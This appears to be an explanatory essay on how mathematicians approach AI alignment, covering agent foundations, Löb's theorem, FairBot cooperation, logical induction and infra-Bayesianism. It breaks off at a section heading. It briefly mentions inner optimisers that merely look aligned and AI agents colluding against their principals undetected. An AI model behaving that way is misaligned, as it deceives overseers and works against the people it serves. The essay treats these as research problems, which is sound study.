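# Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists in AI alignment

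## How pure mathematics met the alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Most people who work on it today are machine-learning researchers, and most of their work consists of experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Since the early 2010s, a much smaller group from pure mathematics, logic and theoretical computer science has worked on it using definitions and theorems.

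The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes alignment research as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight and control. It also warns that methods that work on today's models may not work on more capable ones, and much of the case for bringing in mathematicians starts from that warning.

Mathematicians in this field mostly write about agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal, based on beliefs about the world. An agent can go wrong because its goal is harmful or because its beliefs are false. Levine (2026) illustrates both with a delivery drone in *Math for AI Safety*, an invitation to working mathematicians. The drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even with a harmless goal, it is dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address,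 because it will set the pizza down in traffic. Agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat through a chess engine to a human being, and researchers don't yet agree on what increases along that scale. Levine wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" that would let researchers measure both in an AI system, or establish that the system has neither.

### What a theorem adds to a test

A developer who tests a system in ten thousand trial conversations learns how it behaved in those, but has to extrapolate to similar ones, which is less reliable. Resolution, a non-profit for alignment theory that opened in 2026, was set up to look for principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in training and evaluation will carry over to long, large-scale tasks in the world, where developers have much less control. ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, goes further and concludes that testing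 will not be reliable enough to certify future systems, because it expects them to anticipate and exploit states of the world beyond human experience.

A theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions. One of Levine's examples has a two-line proof. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Levine's example, the players are programs that read each other's source code before moving. A program called CliqueBot cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own, byte for byte. CliqueBot therefore never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. If CliqueBot cooperates, its opponent must be a copy of CliqueBot, which also reads identical code and cooperates. This proof covers every possible opponent, including programs nobody has written, while a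 tournament against a thousand programs would support the claim only for those thousand.

The example also shows what a proof leaves open. This one applies only if each player runs the code it displays. It also does not establish that anyone should want CliqueBot, which defects against a program that does exactly what it does but has different spacing or is written in another language. The fault lies in the specification, the precise statement of what a system must or must not do. CliqueBot meets the specification "never be exploited" but fails a different one, "cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with you."

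Specifications go wrong even in mathematics. Levine imagines a tool for proving inequalities that takes some hypotheses and a proposed inequality and must return either a machine-checkable proof or the answer "unknown". The tool might return a correct proof of a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind, and checking the proof would not reveal the mistake. It might also pass every test and still fail in practice if the test problems use the same standard forms as the training problems. The difficulty is much greater outside mathematics. A company may intend its content recommender to benefit users, leave "benefit" undefined, and measure success by time spent on the platform. Content that leaves people angry or anxious can then score very well.

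A safety theorem is useful only if its assumptions are close to true and its specification is close to what people meant. Theorists are far from having both for the neural networks in use now, as Resolution acknowledges. Among other things, it wants an asymptotic guarantee, meaning a proof that a training procedure reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some algorithms that learn by trial and reward, but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to prove them there. It plans instead to prove theorems under simplifying assumptions about training, and then to bring actual practice as close to those assumptions as it can. This is much weaker than a proof of safety, and the theorem does not by itself establish how much confidence is justified when the assumptions hold only roughly.

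Some mathematicians think the stakes justify the attempt anyway. The number theorist Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, said in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that mathematicians could help prove that complex systems of AI agents will not act in unintended ways. He argued that risks of this size call for "a very high level of assurance".

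### Which specialists came, and for what

Logicians study what a system of axioms can prove, and what it can prove about itself. The second question arises when a program must verify its successor before handing over control. Self-modification was among the first alignment problems that logicians took up.

Learning theorists study what a learner can conclude from limited data, and how many examples or mistakes it needs before it does well. In alignment, they are naturally interested in generalisation, which is whether a system that behaved well in training will also behave well elsewhere.

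Complexity theorists study how much time, memory or communication a problem requires. One branch of the field concerns what a weak checker can verify with the help of a far stronger prover who may be lying. This is a fair model of human oversight of AI, with a human as the checker and a very capable AI system as the prover.

Category theorists study mathematical structures through the maps between them and the ways small structures combine into large ones. They are drawn to the specification side of alignment because a usable model of, say, a power grid has to join many smaller models written in different mathematical languages. Engineers need to know that what they proved about the parts still holds for the whole.

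Levine organises his invitation by field. He assigns logic and game theory the question of when AI agents cooperate, probability the question of what an agent is, algebra that of what a learned concept is, and analysis and geometry that of which solution training selects from the many that fit the data. He aims for AI that is legible (people can understand its internal structure), steerable (they can change its behaviour predictably) and cooperative (it interacts with humans and other AI systems to good overall effect). He leaves what AI ought to do, and who decides, to philosophy, ethics, economics and politics. He also remarks that mathematics has marginalised itself before by treating computational complexity, cryptography and statistics as outside the field. That division hardly matters in alignment, because the formal programmes draw on both mathematicians and people from those neighbouring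 subjects.

### From 2012 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, formerly the Singularity Institute, was the first organisation to treat alignment as a mathematics problem. In November 2012 it held a four-person research workshop, which produced a new probabilistic logic and encouraged the staff to hold more workshops. The following April, MIRI (2013) announced that it would cut back public outreach and concentrate on "Friendly AI math research". MIRI used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that improves itself stably and has humane values.

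MIRI divided the open problems into "philosophy problems", which were too confusing for anyone to state crisply yet, such as how to extrapolate human values, and "math problems", which could already be stated that way. It hoped that the philosophy problems would turn into mathematics over time, and could cite as precedents Claude Shannon's theory of communication, Andrei Kolmogorov's work on complexity, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's axioms for rational choice. Whether alignment can be turned into mathematics in the same way is still disputed.

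The motives were partly practical. Good philosophical and strategic work was hard to buy, whereas a mathematician with the right background could quickly grasp a clearly defined problem and enjoy it without sharing MIRI's worries about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. Workshops were also cheap, at about $5,000 each. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, MIRI used them to find people to hire and introduce others to its agenda, as well as to make progress on the problems.

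That appeal had a drawback, which MIRI noticed early. Work on a problem that appeals to mathematicians with no interest in AI can easily drift towards whatever mathematicians already like. In a published conversation with Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser said the workshops had taught the staff how much a researcher's purpose matters (MIRI, 2014). People who ask "How would an AI use this?" work on different parts of a problem than people who want an interesting logic puzzle or a paper for a mathematics journal.

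Over the next decade other researchers started their own programmes from different premises. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. The same year, Vanessa Kosoy set out a research agenda based on learning theory. In 2021 Christiano, who had worked on some of MIRI's early logic, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which went on to study how to predict a network's behaviour from its internal structure. Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies algebraic geometry to neural networks. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written at ARIA, proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs.

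By then theory, which had once been nearly all of AI safety, had become a minority pursuit. Language models had given safety researchers real systems to examine, and an experiment on one could yield a result in weeks. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, came to think that too little time remained for its mathematical agenda to have much effect. Resolution concedes that none of the existing theory non-profits has yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. The concession carries some weight because several of Resolution's founders came from one of those non-profits.

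Funding returned first, when UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million. The project is an international grant programme for alignment research in general, and AISI raised its total to £27 million when it announced the first 60 awards. Members of AISI's alignment team then joined with Timaeus to start Resolution, in June 2026 according to Pirate Wires (2026). By July, Resolution had a $160 million grant.

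Mathematicians then began to pay attention because of an event outside alignment. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known Paul Erdős problem in discrete geometry, and people who had never given AI much thought began to wonder about their profession. When Tsimerman received his Fields Medal in July, he used the occasion to promote AI safety. "I'm trying to direct people into AI safety as much as I can," he said in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. He had just announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, but in September he instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI) with Andrew Critch of Berkeley, as Jackson reports in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

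Tsimerman also has a reason based on mathematicians' temperament. In Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he says that nobody yet has the right ideas for a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working where nobody knows the answer. This reason would hold even if the useful output turned out to be a definition or an experiment rather than a proof. In November he made the general case for mathematics to a wider public in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), calling mathematics critical to understanding the theoretical foundations of a technology.

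It is harder to judge how far the profession as a whole has moved. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October and recommended partnerships with industry and government. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) lists AI safety among the purposes of these partnerships. But the summit's five working groups dealt mainly with how mathematicians should adapt to AI, and none had safety as its theme.

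Levine distinguishes three ways of being a mathematician. An artisanal mathematician does mathematics by and for humans, and values a theorem for its beauty and the understanding it brings. An industrial mathematician uses AI systems as collaborators, often to produce proofs that a machine can check. A civic mathematician chooses problems to serve communities beyond mathematics, and in particular to help people steer technologies such as AI. One person can be all three, and Levine describes his own article as civic in orientation and industrial in method, since he wrote it with AI collaborators. Unlike an ordinary applied mathematician, a civic mathematician first asks, "of all the theorems we might prove, which ones deserve the effort?" Muehlhauser was asking for much the same thing in 2014. Even with good motives, however, a civic mathematician can spend years on a theorem that no developer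 will ever use.

### Five programmes and a doubt

Five formal programmes now offer answers.

- Agent foundations seeks precise definitions and theorems about agents in general, on the view that people should understand such systems before they build very powerful ones.
- Learning theory tries to prove how well a learner will do, and which solutions its training will favour, under stated assumptions.
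- Work on heuristic arguments looks for reasoned estimates of a network's behaviour that fall short of proof and that researchers may revise when they notice new structure.
- Complexity theory and cryptography supply protocols, debate among them, by which a weak overseer might check a strong system, and also proofs of what no overseer can check.
- Formal verification aims at a machine-checked proof that a system satisfies a stated specification, and at ARIA it has drawn on category theory to write the specifications and the models behind them.

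Sceptics of all five think people with this training would do more good elsewhere, for instance by running experiments on real models. They expect theorems about idealised systems to come too late or never to apply to the systems that companies deploy.

Researchers disagree about whether alignment will ever get a founding theory like Shannon's theory of communication, whether anyone can state its problems in a form that mathematicians could solve and whose solutions would matter, and whether a safety argument has to be a proof. They also disagree about how much mathematicians and theorists can contribute. Research programmes that one person largely defined may be unable to absorb many newcomers, and it is unclear how much established theorists can achieve inside AI companies. Tsimerman expects AI systems to prove theorems better than people within two years. If that happens soon, human theorists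 may be arriving just as their main skill loses its value.

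## The case for understanding agents before building them

Before a bridge is built, an engineer can calculate how it will behave under a given load and change the design if necessary. Engineers in most fields can reason precisely about cases they haven't seen, but AI developers can't, Jeremy Gillen argues in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*. They can measure what a model does today, but they have no theory of how a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human, would behave after it had learned much more, modified itself and dealt with other agents. Gillen thinks people need to change how they understand minds before they can build such a system without causing human extinction.

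This is the founding position of agent foundations, and Gillen shares it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who developed it at MIRI. They claim that some of the most basic questions about agents do not yet have a precise form, and they don't claim to have a theorem that would certify any existing system. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant discuss an agent that builds a successor more intelligent than itself. The successor might be malicious, but they think the deeper problem is that "we don't even know what it means not to be."

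### Agents that are part of their world

The standard model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. To choose an action, it considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives a program of length ℓ weight 2^(−ℓ) so that simpler worlds count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions it does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer could run AIXI, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI itself, and it cannot represent itself as a physical object that someone might copy, damage or switch off.

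Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. A robot in a real room isn't separated from its world in this way. It is smaller than the world it has to model, is made of the same kind of parts, and can alter itself. They call such an agent embedded. Hutter, who proposed AIXI, has since taken up the criticism. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter set out to state AIXI's supposed failures as an embedded agent precisely and prove that they occur.

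Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject into four problems, though they regard these as parts of a single one.

In decision theory, the question is how an embedded agent can choose at all. Ordinary optimisation starts with a function from actions to outcomes and picks the best action. An embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world, and the agent may be able to predict it. If the agent is certain that it will not take action B, it assigns B a probability of zero, and the usual formula for what would happen given B then divides zero by zero.

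The problem of embedded world-models arises because an agent cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it. The true world is therefore not among its hypotheses, and many guarantees for Bayesian learning no longer apply. Even an agent that knew the laws of physics exactly could not work out all their consequences. Researchers call this kind of ignorance logical uncertainty. An agent may also come to describe the world in terms that leave out the things people value, which exist at the level of tables and chairs rather than atoms.

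Robust delegation is the problem of getting a more intelligent successor to pursue the original agent's goals. Humans who build AI systems face it, as do AI systems that improve themselves. Part of the difficulty is that a measure that tracks a goal often stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure. For example, a coach who picks basketball players by height alone should expect them to disappoint, because height is only partly correlated with skill.

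Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside an agent. A search through a rich enough space of possible solutions may find one that is itself an optimiser, with its own goal and a reason to look aligned. Of the four problems, this one is most directly connected to neural networks, because training searches an enormous space of possible networks.

### Löb's theorem and the successor

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, was an obstacle for MIRI's early work on delegation. It limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is an example of a system that can describe its own proofs, because numbers can encode them. The sentence □P means "P is provable in Peano arithmetic". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves □P → P ("if P is provable, then P") only for sentences P that it can prove anyway,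 which may be surprising because mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic.

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose Peano arithmetic proves □P → P.

1. If S has a proof, then Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then P". It can also check the proof of S, so it proves that S is provable. It therefore proves P.
2. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it proves □S → □P.
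3. Combining this with □P → P gives □S → P, which is equivalent to S. Peano arithmetic has now proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, Peano arithmetic also proves □S, and P follows.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If P is a contradiction, □P → P is equivalent to "no contradiction is provable", so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

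Suppose an agent reasons in Peano arithmetic and will build a successor only if it can prove the successor safe. The successor will be more capable, so its maker cannot check all its future actions in advance. A natural design is a successor that acts only after proving, in the same system, that the action is safe. The maker must then prove that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. For each action, this means proving a sentence of the form □P → P, where P is the statement that the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, the maker can do this only if it can already prove P. It would therefore have to prove each action safe itself, which defeats the purpose of building a successor.

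The maker could instead reason in a stronger system, with an extra axiom stating that its successor's system can be trusted. But then each generation must use a weaker system than the one before, so a long line of self-improving agents would keep losing reasoning power.

Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways an agent's trust in its future self can fail. If the agent trusts its future self because it trusts its own reasoning, it is inconsistent. If it trusts its future self without a reason, it tends to be consistent, but it may put off a task forever because it is always confident of doing it later. The positive results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

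The obstacle applies to agents that demand a proof in a fixed formal system, so it does not show that safe successors are impossible. People constantly rely on tools and colleagues without such a proof. The obstacle also leaves open what a designer should build instead.

Löb's theorem can also make a sensible-looking agent choose badly. Demski and Garrabrant give an agent a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent looks for a proof of what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that the $5 yields more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

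Let P be the sentence "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields $0". If P is provable, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of P true. The second half is also true, because the agent does not take the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove □P → P. By Löb's theorem it can then prove P, and given enough time to search, it takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making the $10 the default. Without a default, the choice depends on the order in which the agent searches for proofs. In either case, the agent lacks a sound way to reason about actions it will not take.

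### Why two FairBots cooperate

The same theorem produces cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) wanted an unexploitable program that would cooperate more widely than CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Their program, FairBot, looks for a proof about its opponent instead of simulating it, because two programs that simulate each other never finish. FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

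Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, as Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove. Mutual defection seems just as plausible, since each FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

1. FairBot 2 cooperates if A is provable, and FairBot 1 cooperates if B is provable. Peano arithmetic can verify this from the code, so it proves □A → B and □B → A.
2. Therefore, if A and B are both provable, both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
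3. Anyone with a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of each half: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 3 and 2 together give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. This is what Löb's theorem requires, so Peano arithmetic proves "A and B".

Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The result is cooperation rather than defection because both programs search for a proof of cooperation and defect only if they find none.

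No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, because FairBot never cooperates without a proof that its opponent will too. It also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages, and with some that use a different formal system. Its main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it would score higher by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot. They could not show that PrudentBot was the best possible program of this kind, because they found several obstacles to defining "best".

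FairBot as defined has no limit on how long it searches for a proof. Andrew Critch addressed this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Two FairBots that search only proofs of length up to k cooperate if k is large enough, but how large k must be is still an open problem. Other researchers prefer programs that simulate the opponent but have a small probability of acting without simulating, so that the process stops. According to Levine, they argue this is more robust than relying on Löb's theorem.

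The result is even harder to apply to neural networks. FairBot has to use its opponent's code to prove how the opponent will behave, but a company cannot prove what its own language model will do in a negotiation, even with all the model's weights. Cooperation between programs is also not always good for people. Levine points out that AI agents able to read each other's code might collude against the people they work for, in ways those people could not detect.

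### A market in unproved sentences

FairBot either finds a proof or does not, but a reasoner often needs some degree of confidence in a mathematical claim before it is settled. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

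Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences. On day n, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

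The traders are programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Each trader sees all prices through the current day and decides how much of each sentence to buy or sell. It must compute its strategy for day n in time at most polynomial in n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise, traders could make money at any price on the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" by buying when the price was below 50 cents and selling when it wasn't. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, so the reasoner can always find a stable price.

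The exact criterion depends on what counts as beating the market. Call an assignment of true or false to every sentence a world. On day n, a world is plausible if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence on the theorem prover's list true. Write T₁, …, Tₙ for the trader's transactions up to day n, including the cash it has paid or received, and W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) for their total value in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

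{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. In other words, the trader's possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem prover lists the sentence, the trader risks 50 cents a day. After that, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A logical inductor cannot allow this, so it cannot leave the price at 50 cents.

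The digits of π show what happens when nobody can compute the answer in time. Let the nth sentence be "a certain digit of π is a 7", where the digit's position grows so fast with n that the reasoner can't compute it by day n. Suppose that on infinitely many days the price of that day's sentence is 8 cents or less. A trader that buys at those prices gains at least 2 cents a share on average if about one in ten of its purchases pays $1. If it also limits its losses by never having more than one share's worth of unsettled bets, its profits grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. The same argument rules out prices that stay too high. So the price of the nth sentence on day n must approach 10 cents, long before anyone computes the digit. Once the theorem prover settles a sentence, that sentence's price moves towards $0 or $1.

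This argument assumes that no efficient method, even one that uses the market prices, can pick out a subset of these digits of π in which 7 appears more or less often than one time in ten. Most mathematicians would find that plausible, but nobody has proved it.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. They list all efficient traders, give each a budget, and combine them into a single trading firm in which traders later on the list carry less weight. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true. These amounts never add up to more than $1, so the firm cannot exploit the market. If any individual trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so no trader can.

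The criterion implies that the prices obey the laws of probability in the limit. If a program can quickly generate a sequence of theorems, the market learns to price them near $1, even if the proofs take far longer to find. A logical inductor also develops accurate beliefs about its own prices and trusts its future beliefs more than its current ones. This self-trust does not require the kind of proof that Löb's theorem rules out. However, it concerns beliefs and does not determine which successor an agent should build.

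*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls logical induction the "crown jewel" of the literature on logical uncertainty. But it is impractical as an algorithm because it runs extremely slowly and is not designed to make decisions, even about which questions to think about next. No computable formula can give the day by which the price of each provable sentence will have come close to $1, because such a formula would let a computer decide whether any given sentence is provable, which is impossible.

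### Why it has not reached practice

Critics object that after more than a decade, agent foundations has not changed how anyone builds AI, and Resolution concedes the same about theory non-profits in general. A developer would also find the three results hard to use, because none of them mentions training or weights, or yields a rule for choosing one network design over another.

Garrabrant and colleagues accept part of this. They write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use" and compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's 1960s theory of prediction. Solomonoff's ideal predictor, on which AIXI builds, combines every computable hypothesis, giving more weight to simple ones and to those that predict well. No computer can run it, but practical machine-learning methods also combine many predictors and give more weight to accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues hope that logical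 induction will play a similar role for reasoning about logic, and that engineers can more easily make a system reliable if they can relate it to an ideal that provably behaves well.

The comparison shows that an uncomputable theory can share its basic idea with useful methods, but not that those methods came from the theory or that engineers would have been worse off without it. There is better evidence that the work has lasted as theory than that it has influenced deployed systems. Levine reports that researchers have checked FairBot-style cooperation in the proof assistant Lean, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives FairBot's cooperation with itself in an appendix.

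Supporters have another reply that doesn't depend on applications. Demski and Garrabrant feel that they understand how an agent like AIXI works, and they want to understand embedded agents equally well. Gillen thinks a theory of embedded agents would let people ask more precise questions about what a superintelligence will do, and that past work in agent foundations points towards much of what they need to know. If he is right, a lack of applications so far is weak evidence against the programme, since the theory doesn't exist yet. But supporters of a programme that was making no progress could give the same reply, and an outsider would have little way to tell the difference. The reply also assumes that there is enough time to finish the theory.

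### From MIRI to Resolution

MIRI largely gave up hope of completing its technical agenda in time, and its work on agent foundations wound down. Yudkowsky, a co-author of the FairBot paper, came to the same view. But that view is compatible with thinking the questions were the right ones, and some of the researchers still want to answer them.

In 2026 a new agent foundations team formed at Resolution, the alignment-theory non-profit. Its members are Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. The team plans to recruit more experienced researchers soon, and interns and junior researchers later. Gillen says it will continue in the spirit of the MIRI team, and he recommends *Embedded Agency* as the best explanation of why its work matters.

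Gillen lists three current projects. One is to understand what concepts are, building on earlier work called Condensation. Another is about trust and legitimacy, including some questions raised by the successor problem. The third is to find better foundations for game theory. He also wants curiosity to guide the work, alongside concern about extinction. Without curiosity, he thinks, researchers easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. MIRI's staff had the opposite worry in 2014, that people who came for an interesting puzzle would lose sight of the work's purpose.

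The team joined Resolution partly to use AI to speed up its research, though Gillen isn't sure how much this will help. He worried at first that Resolution's plans to automate alignment research might also make AI systems more capable and so leave less time. He thinks Resolution will probably avoid research that improves general capabilities, but he says joining does not mean endorsing all its other work.

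Gillen acknowledges the main weakness of agent foundations, which is that, like most AI safety work in his opinion, it "is unlikely to be very useful if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is developed soon". He generally gives higher priority to delaying or stopping the race towards superintelligence than to technical safety research.

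## The case for a learning theory with guarantees

Like the agent foundations researchers, Vanessa Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of agents, but she builds hers on learning theory. Her agents have to learn their model of the world, and learning theorists already know how to prove how much data a learner needs and how much it loses while learning. Kosoy (2023) argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that such a theory would let researchers prove that a particular AI design is aligned, or at least reach conjectures as well supported as those behind cryptography.

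Such a proof would still rest on assumptions. Kosoy compares it to a provably secure protocol, which does not protect a user whose password is their birthday. But she would rather check a stated list of assumptions than trust a chain of informal steps, any of which could contain an unnoticed error.

Developers who want an AI system to learn its users' values need to know whether it will see enough evidence to do so in a practical amount of time. In Kosoy's terms, an agent has learned a fact once its behaviour is optimal given that fact. A theorem about how quickly an agent approaches optimal behaviour therefore also shows what it can learn and how fast.

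She also thinks that every basic question about agency matters for safety, even if it has no obvious link to alignment. If an AI system lacks some aspect of agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect people from dangerous AI. If it has that aspect without its designers knowing why, it is probably misaligned, because alignment is a small target and they will have left something important out. The second half of this argument is weaker, because someone who expects training on human data to bring a system close to human values would not accept it.

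### Regret and realizability

Regret is how much worse a learner does over time than the best policy in a stated comparison class. Suppose one slot machine pays $1 on 60% of plays and another pays $1 on 40%. Over 1,000 plays, someone who knew this would earn about $600. A learner who has to find out which machine is better and earns $570 has a regret of about $30. A regret bound is a proven limit on regret, given as a function of the number of rounds T, that holds whichever hypothesis is true. If the bound is √T, regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the limit on average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

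Most such theorems assume realizability, which means that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. This assumption is reasonable when the environment is two slot machines. It fails for an agent that is smaller than its world, as Kosoy explained on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP (Filan, 2021). The agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler to compute than the agent. The world contains the agent and much else, so it cannot be one of these hypotheses. Other agents add to the problem, because two agents cannot each simulate the other.

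A Bayesian's predictions converge to what actually happens when realizability holds, but there is no general guarantee without it. Kosoy describes the ordinary Bayesian agent as dogmatic because it is certain that the world has low computational complexity, and no evidence can change this belief.

Learning theorists have tried other ways around the problem. One is to add to the regret bound a penalty that grows with the distance between the true environment and the learner's hypotheses. As Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, this typically requires a hypothesis that is approximately right everywhere, but realistic approximations hold only in particular regions. Another is to let the environment change adversarially between trials, but then learning often requires an impractical amount of data.

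### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's own solution, which she developed with Alexander Appel, is infra-Bayesianism. It replaces the ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, a single probability distribution over what the agent might observe, with a set of distributions. For one toss of a coin, the set might contain every distribution that gives heads a probability between 0.3 and 0.45. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members.

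The agent judges each action by its worst case. If M(a) is the set of distributions that hypothesis M allows after action a, the value of the action is

f(a) = the minimum, over all distributions in M(a), of the expected reward.

The agent picks the action with the highest value. If it has several hypotheses, it gives each a prior probability and averages their worst cases.

Kosoy's standard illustration is an infinite sequence of bits in which every second bit (say, each one at an even place) is 0 and the others may be anything. Suppose the agent earns $1 for each bit it predicts correctly.

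1. The hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. In some of them the odd bits are all 1, in others they are random, and in others they are whatever defeats the agent.
2. Over 1,000 bits, the agent guesses 0 at the 500 even places and earns $500 under every distribution in the set.
3. At the odd places, an agent that guesses by a fixed rule can guarantee nothing, because some sequence in the set has the opposite bit every time.
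4. If the agent can toss a coin that the environment cannot predict, each guess at an odd place is right half the time, whatever the bit is. This adds $250 on average. It cannot guarantee more, because the set includes sequences of fair coin tosses.

The agent can therefore guarantee itself $500 without a coin and an average of $750 with one. According to a comment in the discussion thread *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an agent with unpredictable random bits behaves like a player at equilibrium in a zero-sum game against "Murphy", an imaginary opponent who always picks the worst case. According to the same comment, the pessimism comes from wanting to prove lower limits on how well the agent will do.

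In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Filan (2022) asked Kosoy what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. An average is a single distribution, so it assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits, perhaps one half to each value. Suppose someone offers a bet before each odd place that pays $2 if the bit is 1 and costs $1 if it is 0. An agent that averages this way values each bet at 50 cents and accepts. If the odd bits are all 0, it loses $500 over 1,000 places. An agent that uses the worst-case rule declines. A Bayesian with more hypotheses would notice the run of zeros and stop betting, but an environment that could compute the agent's beliefs could still make it lose every bet it accepted.

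If the odd bits are in fact all 1, however, the agent that declined to bet has passed up $1,000. It can avoid this only if it also considers the hypothesis that the odd bits are all 1, in which case it can learn that this is true and start betting. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy show that an agent with low regret on all of them earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true one guarantees. This still requires a weaker form of realizability, in which the world must fit inside at least one of the sets but no hypothesis has to describe it completely.

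The worst-case rule also handles some puzzles from decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave open what the predictor will do and treat a false prediction as impossible. The set of distributions after a false prediction is empty, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite, so a false prediction is never the worst case. The agent plans as though the prediction will be correct, so it takes only the closed box. The method fails in some versions of the problem, such as one where both boxes are transparent and the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never arises. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series, states the condition under which the method works, called pseudocausality.

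### The 2025 theorems

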